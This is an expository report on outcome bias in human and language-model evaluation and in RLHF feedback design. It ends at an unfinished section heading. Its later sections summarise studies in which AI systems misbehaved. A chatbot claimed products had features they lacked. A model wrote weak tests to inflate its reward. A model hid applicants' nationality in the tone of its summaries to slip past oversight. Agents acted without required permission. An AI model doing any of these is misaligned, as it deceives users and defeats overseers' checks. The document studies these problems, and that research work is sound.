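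Staged release has a simpler justification in reviews of decisions, because a rating recorded before the reviewer learned the outcome can't have been influenced by it, provided nothing leaked. Forensic studies provide little evidence on whether the later rating, made once the outcome is known, is also fairer.

### Results-blind review at scientific journals

Scientific journals have a similar problem. A reviewer is supposed to judge whether a study's methods are sound, but usually knows what the study found. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Mahoney that measured how results affect reviewers' judgments. Reviewers received one of five versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and methods but different or missing results. They rated the methods, the presentation of the data, the scientific contribution and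 the case for publication nearly twice as high when the results were positive as when they were negative. Reviewers can reasonably find some results more interesting than others, but that doesn't justify rating identical methods differently.

Button and colleagues explain how a reviewer can make this mistake while appearing careful. Suppose a study is so small that it has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. If the study finds nothing, the reviewer blames its size and recommends rejection, but if it finds an effect, the reviewer may be impressed that the effect appeared despite the small sample.

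But the small sample is a serious weakness in both cases. Suppose one in five hypotheses is true, small studies detect 20% of real effects, and a study of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a positive result. Out of 1,000 small studies, 200 test true hypotheses and produce 40 positive results, while 800 test false ones and also produce 40, so half of the positive results are wrong. Larger studies that detect 80% of real effects would produce 160 correct positive results and 40 false ones, so only a fifth would be wrong. A reviewer who excuses a small sample because the result was positive is therefore overlooking a reason to doubt that result.

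To prevent this, the journal *BMC Psychology* began a trial of results-free review in 2016. Editors and reviewers first assess a manuscript's rationale and methods with the results hidden, so the decision cannot depend on what the study found. Button and colleagues expect researchers to put more effort into sound methods if journals reward them, but say that this effect needs to be measured. Mahoney's experiment shows how large a bias results-free review could remove, but it did not test how well the policy works at journals.

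Journals can hide outcomes from reviewers more easily than an organization that reviews its failures can. A paper's methods and results are usually in separate sections, so the results are easy to remove. A submission also reveals less about the outcome than a request to investigate an incident does, because researchers submit papers whatever they found, although they are more likely to do so when the results are strong.

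Reviewing a plan before any results exist is safer still, because no outcome can leak to the reviewers. Fischbacher and Wolff (2023), in *Symposium "Pre-results review"*, report that the journal *Experimental Economics* invited researchers to submit proposals before collecting data. A company could likewise review a sample of planned updates before anyone installs them. It would learn how well its engineers make decisions and might prevent some losses, but it couldn't do this in an emergency, when there is no time for a review.

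"Blinded peer review" usually means hiding the authors' names. Reviewers can still see the results, so trials of it are not evidence about the effect of hiding outcomes. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found that this kind of blinding had no clear effect on the quality of reviewers' reports in three trials covering 1,024 manuscripts (d = 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.36).

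### Disagreement that remains

Hiding the outcome doesn't make reviewers agree. St Emlyn's points out that every case in the British study of case notes received the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. Knowing the outcome may even make reviewers agree more. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarizes a talk by Frederick Cheney, who worked with Caplan on the anesthesia study. When pairs of reviewers independently read the same claims, their agreement was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary. They agreed more about permanent injuries, possibly because a grave injury pushed both toward a harsh verdict. An organization that introduces blinding may therefore see its reviewers agree less often, but that wouldn't prove that their judgments had become worse.

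Other evidence is more encouraging. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anesthesiologists who reviewed 48 mishaps agreed more than chance would predict about whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error (p < .0001). But the p-value doesn't measure how strongly they agreed, and with so many judgments even weak agreement can be highly significant.

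Using several reviewers reduces the effect of individual strictness but not of a bias they share. In the invented example, the average rating of the engineer's decision is 6.0 without the outcome and 4.0 after the loss, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5. If 6.0 is the right answer, a panel's typical error is the square root of its squared bias plus its squared random error, which is 2.5 divided by the square root of the number of reviewers:

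| Number of reviewers | Typical error if they know of the loss | Typical error if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

With these numbers, two blind reviewers do better than any number of reviewers who know about the loss, because the informed panel's error never falls below 2.0. A single blind reviewer is still unreliable, so much of the benefit of blinding depends on having a second one. The reviewers need to submit separate ratings before they discuss the case, since otherwise they may adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first.

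Clear standards could reduce the disagreement itself. Cheney recommended practice guidelines but recognized that they are expensive to write. Hugh and Dekker warn that experts who know the outcome sometimes search for a guideline that the doctor appears to have broken. They describe a surgeon who gave a diabetic patient two antibiotics after a toenail operation. The patient developed an infection that led to the amputation of the leg below the knee, and an expert cited a handbook to argue that the surgeon should have added a third antibiotic. Hugh and Dekker reply that the handbook's advice suited later stages of such infections, and that the first two drugs were appropriate at the start. A company that wants to judge the engineer by its backup policy should therefore decide which rules apply, and what exceptions they allow, before the reviewers learn that the data was lost.

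## Language models as evaluators: how outcomes sway them and what helps

Developers now use language models to score much of what AI systems produce, because people can't read it all. These judges are often given the outcome along with the record, so they could make the same errors as human reviewers. In the few direct tests, some recent models showed little or no hindsight bias when they estimated the chances of everyday events, but a verdict in the prompt considerably changed judges' scores of AI agents' work. Telling a model to disregard information is about as unreliable as telling a person to. Blinding is easier with models than with people, because the same model can judge the case again in a new call that omits the outcome.

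### Estimating probabilities after the outcome

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a version of Fischhoff's experiment on six model configurations (a configuration is a model with particular settings). The materials were 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. An invented example would be a woman who leaves her bicycle unlocked outside a shop and finds it either gone or still there. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so one answer couldn't influence another. There were four conditions:

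| Condition | What the model read | What it had to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight | The situation | How likely the outcome is |
| Hindsight with instruction | The situation, the outcome and an instruction to set the outcome aside | How likely the outcome would have seemed beforehand |
| Hindsight without instruction | The situation and the outcome | How likely the outcome would have seemed beforehand |
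| Confirmation | The situation and the outcome | The foresight question again |

With the instruction, four of the configurations gave estimates slightly below those made in foresight, the reverse of the usual human error. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 1.94 points below at its low reasoning setting and 3.97 below at its high one. The other two configurations were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang had planned to test only for a shift in the same direction as the human error, so the reversal is a descriptive finding.

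Dropping the instruction raised the hindsight estimates by 3.93 points in Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 in Flash at the high setting. Without the instruction, Flash was still about 3 points below foresight, and Sonnet can't have been more than about 2 points above it. Fischhoff's students were 9.2 points too high despite a similar instruction. All the models' shifts were smaller than the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest.

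It is unclear why the hindsight estimates fell below the foresight estimates. The models may have overcorrected, but the instruction can't be the whole reason, since Flash's estimates also fell below foresight without it. Jhang lists other possible influences: the situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, the hindsight question was worded differently, and the foresight estimates were noisy.

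Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. In the confirmation condition, where the outcome has already happened and the right answer is 100%, this reduced the error by 4.19 points in Sonnet 5.5 but increased it by 10.68 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. This error comes from giving too little weight to a stated fact, so it isn't hindsight bias. Asking for five estimates also changed the hindsight shift in Flash at the high setting, from 3.99 points below foresight to 0.54 above it. Anyone using this method should therefore test it on the particular model and question.

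These situations were brief and included no decision to evaluate, so the results don't measure outcome bias. They also may not apply to long records. Jhang mentions a study of clinical timelines by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), which found that knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments in a way consistent with hindsight bias. An incident log is more like a patient's timeline than a two-line story about a bicycle, so this finding is a reason not to assume the models are immune to hindsight bias.

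### When the judge sees the verdict

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured how a visible result changes a judge's scores of AI agents. The agents had to write tests that would detect unfixed bugs in real software. Running each test once on the buggy software gave one of three visible results: the test didn't run, it passed, or it failed, as a test that detects the bug should.

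The researchers then ran a check that neither the agents nor the judge could see. A good test had to fail before the real fix, pass after it, and still fail after an unrelated change to the software. Of 1,255 trajectories (full records of an agent's steps), 208 produced a test that met this standard. The main judge, the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, rated the quality of the work on five scales.

Yan and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the ratings separated good tests from bad ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

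| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trajectory | 0.728 | – |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) |
| The trajectory and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) |
| The trajectory without the raw output of the agent's tools | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) |

The verdict changed the scores and, by this measure, made them more accurate, because the verdict is evidence about quality. All 208 good tests were among the 722 attempts that ran and failed on the buggy software, and none of the other 533 attempts could meet the hidden standard. A scorer that ignored the trajectory and gave 1 to those 722 attempts and 0 to the rest would reach an AUC of about 0.75, which is better than the judge achieved by reading the trajectory alone.

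The higher figure is misleading if it is read as a measure of how well the judge understood the agent's work. A team that already records the verdict would then count it twice, once directly and once through the judge's score. Yan and colleagues added the informed score to a statistical model that already had the verdict and the blind score, and found no detectable gain (the interval for the change in AUC was −0.005 to 0.027). So a team seems to lose little by recording a blind score and the verdict separately, and can then see how much each contributes.

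The study doesn't measure outcome bias, because every trajectory came with its true verdict. To test for the bias, researchers would have to show the judge the same trajectory twice, once marked as a success and once as a failure. The hidden check also measures the quality of the finished test, not the quality of the agent's decisions, and a careful agent can still produce a test that fails.

A blind score is useful only if the judge is good enough. The 32B judge's blind score added 0.050 to the AUC of a model given the verdict and the cost of the run, but scores from four smaller judge configurations made no detectable difference. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how many tests it ran, could provide most of what the larger judge's score added. These figures may not carry over to other work, since 91% of the good tests came from two of the seven software projects.

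### False verdicts and old decisions

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, did give judges false verdicts. Their judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed a case three times without a hint, then three more times with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

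The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination but still failed the agent. A judge should give an expert's opinion some weight, since the expert may have noticed something the judge missed. But for the two Claude models in the study, 67% and 75% of these harmful reversals came after the judge had investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion. Smaller models more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence. A panel of language models sorted the reversals into these types, so the percentages depend partly on how reliable that panel was.

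On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. This is a concern for incident reviews, where the reviewer often learns from the file that something went wrong. However, the experiment tested the effect of an expert's verdict, which is different from an outcome. It is closer to telling a reviewer that her manager has already called the engineer reckless than to telling her that the data was lost.

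Brown and colleagues also used a one-line instruction to warn the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. If those rates held elsewhere, the instruction would improve accuracy only when the judge alone is right in more than 58% of the cases where it and the note disagree. At 58%, the 13-point gain on correct verdicts balances the 18-point loss on wrong ones. The instruction may also help less in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned only from 18% to 16%.

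Past decisions on other cases can also sway a model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, together with a written policy and three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In a separate run, the effect was 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong, 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on them, and 39.0 with neither.

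The largest Claude and GPT models in the study showed no detectable shift toward the recorded decisions. In one version of the test, GPT-6.1 Sol moved 7.9 points away from them. The same model gave estimates below the foresight level in Jhang's experiment, so it may generally overcorrect, but two small effects on such different tasks are weak evidence of that.

Past cases still affected the models' judgments after the recorded decisions were removed. In all six Claude and GPT models, the approval rate for borderline requests was 13 to 41 points lower next to cases that clearly deserved approval than next to cases that clearly deserved denial. A borderline request apparently looks weaker beside a strong one. An organization that mixes uneventful files with a harmful one should therefore give a language-model judge each file in a separate call, because the other files may change the rating.

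### Blinding a model with a fresh call

A person who has learned that the data was lost can't unlearn it. A language model's answer depends on its training and on the text it receives in that call, and nothing carries over from earlier calls unless the surrounding software passes it on. If a new prompt contains the engineer's file but doesn't mention the loss, the model is in the same position as a reviewer who never heard of it.

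Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this kind of blinding with instructions to ignore information. They studied information about race and gender rather than outcomes, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave when the prompt left out the person's race and gender.

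| What the model had to do | Distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Avoid discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Decide from a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The distances are in logits, the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". A distance of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%, and 2.49 would turn it into 92%. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions did partly reduce the models' tendency to favor particular groups, so an average across groups could look fairer while individual decisions became less like blind decisions. This can also happen when people receive a warning.

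The redacted copy contained only what a blind model would see, but it still failed because the original was earlier in the same conversation. Deleting the outcome from the file therefore isn't enough if the judge has already read the outcome in that call.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sent a prompt of their choosing to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them, the models used the tool in only 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% or 33% of them, depending on the instruction. When the researchers supplied the answer from a properly blinded copy, the models mostly adopted it, and the exceptions were easy to find because the record contained both answers. A developer would do better to build the call to a blinded copy into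 the review process than to let the judge decide when and how to make it.

Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may follow the instructions better. But the reasons for using a fresh call don't depend on how well a model ignores information.

Fresh calls also let an organization measure the outcome effect for a single case without comparing groups of evaluators. It could send the same file to one model twenty times with the loss included and twenty times without it, then compare the average ratings.

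A model judge can still learn the outcome in ways that don't arise with a paper file. Brown and colleagues' judges could inspect the computer system after the agent had finished with it. A judge with the same access to the engineer's server would soon notice that the data was gone, however carefully someone had edited the log. To stay blind to the outcome, it would need a copy of the server from before the loss, or no access at all. A judge that can search the web might also find news of the incident.

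### When training data reveals the outcome

A fresh call can't remove what a model learned in training. If a well-known incident happened before the model's training data ended, that data may include the outcome, and the model may be able to identify the incident even from a file with the outcome removed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether an instruction can solve this problem. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions about past events, some from before the end of every model's training data and others from after it. The prompt told the models to use only what people knew before January 1, 2023. This instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between events the models could have read about and those they could not. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data covered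 political events so heavily.

Li and colleagues tested whether the older events were easier to predict. They used questions about the last three months of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after GPT-5.1's ended. On a version of the Brier score where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On later events that were in neither model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from having the answers in its training data.

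Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the leak. When the models had to reason step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date, yet the gap in accuracy remained. The gap was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), although slightly less of their reasoning contained such references.

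Outcome leaks from training data matter little for a private incident from last week, provided nobody has trained the model on the company's records. For a famous case, an organization could use a model whose training data ended before the incident. The organization could also change the names and dates, but a distinctive sequence of events may still identify the case. Asking the model in a separate call how the case ended would reveal some leaks, though a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the model had learned nothing about the case.

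### What a blinded judge still needs to see

Blinding should remove the outcome and keep the evidence about the decision. Many automated evaluations instead show the judge only the end of the agent's work.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what such judges miss. One program simulated a customer-support agent that followed the correct procedure, and a second program inserted a single fault into some runs. In one type of fault, the agent paid a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. If the customer happened to be eligible for a full refund, this careless decision led to the same amount and final reply as a correct run.

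A language model judge given only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so it was reacting to the kind of request and had no ability to detect these faults. When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

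The judge's instructions mattered as well as the evidence it saw. In a later test, a judge that saw every step but was told to evaluate only the reply flagged faulty runs more often than matching faultless runs by 69 percentage points, compared with 100 points for the judge told to check each step. However, the judge that checked each step rarely noticed when the agent had added a false promise to its reply.

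Mohammadi inserted these faults, and real ones can look different. When a language model played the agent, a rule-based check found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, while the judge that saw only the reply flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the check, compared with 4 for the step-by-step judge. In all 13 faulty runs, the agent had stopped too early, which a reader can often tell from the reply.

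A judge also needs the material the agent had to work from. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe an AI assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had found didn't include a cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer approved it all three times, but when it also saw the passages, it found a price range in one of them.

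On a larger collection of such checks, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing at random would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Having the sources made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed more than tenfold. For the engineer's update, the source material would include the backup policy and the server's condition at the time.

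It is less clear whether to include a model answer. Showing the real fix made little difference in Yan and colleagues' study. For news summaries, which can be good in many ways, Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested older models and found that reference answers usually raised accuracy but also led judges to penalize valid solutions that differed from the reference. A judge given "wait for the nightly backup" as the model answer might therefore mark down an engineer who had protected the data another way.

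## Collecting feedback on AI behavior

Developers train AI systems partly on ratings of their behavior, so raters who mark down careful actions that happened to end badly can teach a model to avoid those actions. Collecting the rating before anyone knows the result prevents this, but a rater who never learns the result may miss a false statement that the result would have exposed. Developers can instead collect one rating before the rater learns the result and another after. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, but apparently haven't tested whether training on both ratings improves a model's behavior.

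### How a rating becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preferences. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a probability:

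chance that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. At two points the figure is 88%.

Some tasks, such as mathematics problems, can be rated by outcome alone, without a human rater. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a program can check the final answer and give a positive reward if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

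According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), developers learn mostly from coarse signals, such as a user's thumbs up or down for a whole response. Suppose an AI agent now installs the company's updates, and one of them destroys data. A thumbs down doesn't show whether the user objected to the agent's decision or was upset about losing the data.

### The case for rating after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own forecast of how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can make the forecast too optimistic. Training a chatbot on such ratings rewards it for raising false hopes.

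In the main test, a chatbot advised shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper, chose one of three products or none, and rated the chatbot. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the larger model had simulated the shopper finding out whether the product met the requirement. Each version learned from 10,000 comparisons.

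Liang and colleagues also gave each shopper a true score for the outcome. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8. In one training setup, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' true score was −0.71. The chatbot trained on delayed ratings averaged only 0.41 for satisfaction, but the true score was 0.18. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The first chatbot claimed that two did, while the second admitted that none did.

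They then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot:

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on delayed ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret about the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one of them left people much worse off. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal deception.

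It is weaker evidence for letting results influence ratings in general. The result was useful here because it revealed a fact that the chatbot already had in its table. A rater who could see the table would have caught the false claim without knowing what the shopper bought, but the main comparisons didn't include such a rater. In some cases the table didn't specify the feature, so the only honest answer was that the chatbot didn't know. If a shopper bought the product anyway and was disappointed, a delayed rating could penalize that answer.

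### The case for rating before the consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for keeping results out of ratings. An AI system that learns from results will learn any strategy that produces good ones, including strategies its developers would reject if they understood them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an action gets only its own immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base the score on what the action led to.

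In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that it never saw. The model trained with MONA received the same step-by-step rewards and earned a lower total, but it wrote better code.

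In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each one from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

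Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's approval score with the result a frozen model got when it finished the task. The hidden signals returned, even though each action was still trained only on its own score. This wasn't due to luck, so averaging over more cases wouldn't solve the problem.

MONA has drawbacks too. The model won't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize it as good, as with the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent deception within a single answer, which is the problem Liang and colleagues studied. Farquhar and colleagues accept that delayed feedback addresses that problem, but they think that keeping foresight ratings and dealing with deception by other means is safer for very capable future systems. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems that existed in early 2025.

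The two papers conflict less than they appear to. The raters in *RLHS* needed facts that the chatbot had, and *MONA* rules out approval based on what happened next. In the shopping case, showing raters everything the AI system knew, but not the result, would address both concerns. This is harder when nobody can tell which facts matter until something goes wrong.

### Scoring the steps or the final result

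Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to reward an AI system's individual steps (process supervision) or its final result (outcome supervision). The early comparisons used mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that rewarding final answers efficiently produced correct answers, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or something close to it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of a solution and trained a model to do the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain over training on final answers at about 8%.

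Later theory makes that gap look less fundamental. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. That factor could still be large for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Outcomes also have more chances to mislead when AI agents do the work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also got better at finding its first wrong step. The gains were smaller and less consistent for agents' work than for mathematics, because agents often fail by leaving something out, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

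An agent can also succeed while breaking the rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of these successful runs (28%) they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. On the hardest tasks the share was 45%. A reward based only on outcomes would treat all 921 runs as equally good. Collecting more runs wouldn't help, because a breach of privacy that doesn't affect the result earns the full reward every time.

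Raters can also misjudge steps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that training on step rewards will favor an action that leads to a worse final outcome if the rewards add up in its favor. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), scoring the reasoning with a language model added about 25% to training time, and the scorer seemed to reward text that merely sounded like careful thought.

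Using both step scores and outcomes may be best. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trained research agents on step scores and on the quality of their final reports. Average performance on three benchmarks fell by 3.5 points without the step scores and by 2.3 points without the outcome signal for the research steps.

### When luck averages out

Outcome bias may do less damage in training than in the review of a single engineer, because training combines many ratings. Suppose each rating of the update agent follows this formula:

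rating = quality of the decision + b × outcome

The outcome is 0 if the update goes smoothly and −1 if it destroys data. In the engineer example, knowing about the loss lowered the average rating from 6.0 to 4.0, so b is 2. Over many cases, the second term averages out to b times the expected outcome.

Now compare two policies, meaning two ways for the agent to choose its actions. A careful policy loses data in 1% of updates and a hasty one in 5%. If raters can't tell them apart from the files and give both 6.0, the averages are:

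careful policy: 6.0 − 2 × 0.01 = 5.98

hasty policy: 6.0 − 2 × 0.05 = 5.90

The outcome term gives the careful policy a 0.08-point advantage, so it adds information that the raters lacked. If they had already marked the hasty policy down for its risk, the term would count that risk twice, but the extra penalty would be small. A reward model that isn't given the results will learn roughly these averages, because it has to give identical files the same score whatever the outcome.

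With few cases, though, luck can easily hide the difference. This table shows how often the number of losses would rank the two policies correctly:

| Rated updates per policy | Hasty policy has more losses | Equal | Careful policy has more losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 20 | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| 100 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The problem is worse when developers want to assign credit to one step in a long run. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training punishes a good search query if the run later fails and rewards a useless one if the run succeeds by luck. Developers can rerun the task with a different query, but the number of reruns they need grows with the inverse square of the query's effect, so an effect half as large takes four times as many reruns. Surio and colleagues kept the later random draws the same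 in both versions, so that luck affected both equally. The share of steps credited in the wrong direction fell from 21.7% to 6.9%. This method requires an environment that developers can replay exactly, which rules out most interactions with real customers.

Severe harms may be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose one loss in a hundred destroys something irreplaceable. Such losses would occur in 0.01% of updates under the careful policy and 0.05% under the hasty one. If raters see 1,000 updates from each, there is a 55% chance that neither set contains such a loss. The ratings would then include no penalty for the worst danger unless raters had judged the risk in advance.

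The largest distortion arises when people send only failures for rating. Every outcome is then −1, so both policies get the same average rating of 4.0. The careful policy's penalty is 2 points instead of 0.02, which is 100 times too large, while the hasty policy's is 20 times too large. The penalty grows by a factor of 1 divided by the harm rate, so the safest policies' penalties are exaggerated most. A thumbs-down button could have this effect if people use it mainly after something goes wrong.

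Developers can correct for the selection if they also rate some uneventful cases. A thousand careful updates produce about 10 losses. Developers could rate all 10 losses and a random 10 of the other 990 updates, counting each uneventful case 99 times. With average ratings of 4.0 for the losses and 6.0 for the uneventful cases, this gives (10 × 4.0 + 990 × 6.0) ÷ 1,000 = 5.98, the correct average for all 1,000 updates.

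### Putting the remedies into a rating form

Research on how people check AI output gives an idea of the costs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They paid £1.95 for ten tables, which took about nine minutes, not counting the instructions. At that rate, a minute of a rater's time costs about 21p. The times in this table are rough guesses:

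| Remedy | What the form contains | Extra cost per item | Evidence from feedback on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | A sentence stating that raters should judge the action by what the AI system knew | 5 seconds, 2p | Mostly carried over from psychology and auditing |
| Accountability | Early notice that raters must explain how they reached each rating | 60 seconds, 21p | Carried over; a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect |
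| Alternatives | Two ways the same action could have ended differently, and one reason for the actual result | 90 seconds, 32p | Carried over from psychology |
| Prior probability | A failure rate for similar actions | 5 seconds, 2p, plus the cost of the estimate | Carried over, mainly from invented accidents |
| Blinding | A file that ends before the result | No extra rating time, but some preparation | Researchers have collected such ratings, but not to test for outcome bias |

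A warning for raters should state the standard they are to apply, because the instructions that reduced outcome bias in Clarkson, Emby and Watt's study stated one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that raters interpret words such as "helpful" differently, and recommends concrete criteria with examples. The question "Was this a reasonable action, given the backup policy and the log?" leaves less room for the data loss to influence the rating than "How good was this?" The evidence on one-line instructions for language-model judges is mixed.

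Beck and colleagues ran the closest test of accountability in this setting by offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants. The bonus made no consistent difference, possibly because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying hard. The test concerned errors in a table, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would reduce outcome bias.

In the same experiment, some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But a feedback form that requires an explanation only for low ratings may get fewer low ratings, so it should require the same amount of writing for every rating.

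Writing about alternatives would more than double the cost of an item at these rates, so it makes most sense when the rater already knows something went wrong. Raters also need enough time, because pressure encourages shortcuts.

A failure rate is easy to display and could be especially useful for judging AI agents, which often repeat similar actions thousands of times. If the form shows that a type of update loses data 1% or 5% of the time, raters can take the risk into account from the first case instead of waiting for enough losses to accumulate. As in other reviews, someone who doesn't know the result should choose which past actions count as similar.

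Asking raters to judge a decision before the agent acts is the surest way to blind them to the outcome. For past actions, software can cut the log at the moment of the decision, and a language-model judge can rate the shortened file in a fresh call. Some training methods already hide results. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026), an analyzer draws advice from successful runs and checks whether it applies to another run without receiving that run's success label, although the log may still reveal whether the run succeeded.

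### A two-pass form

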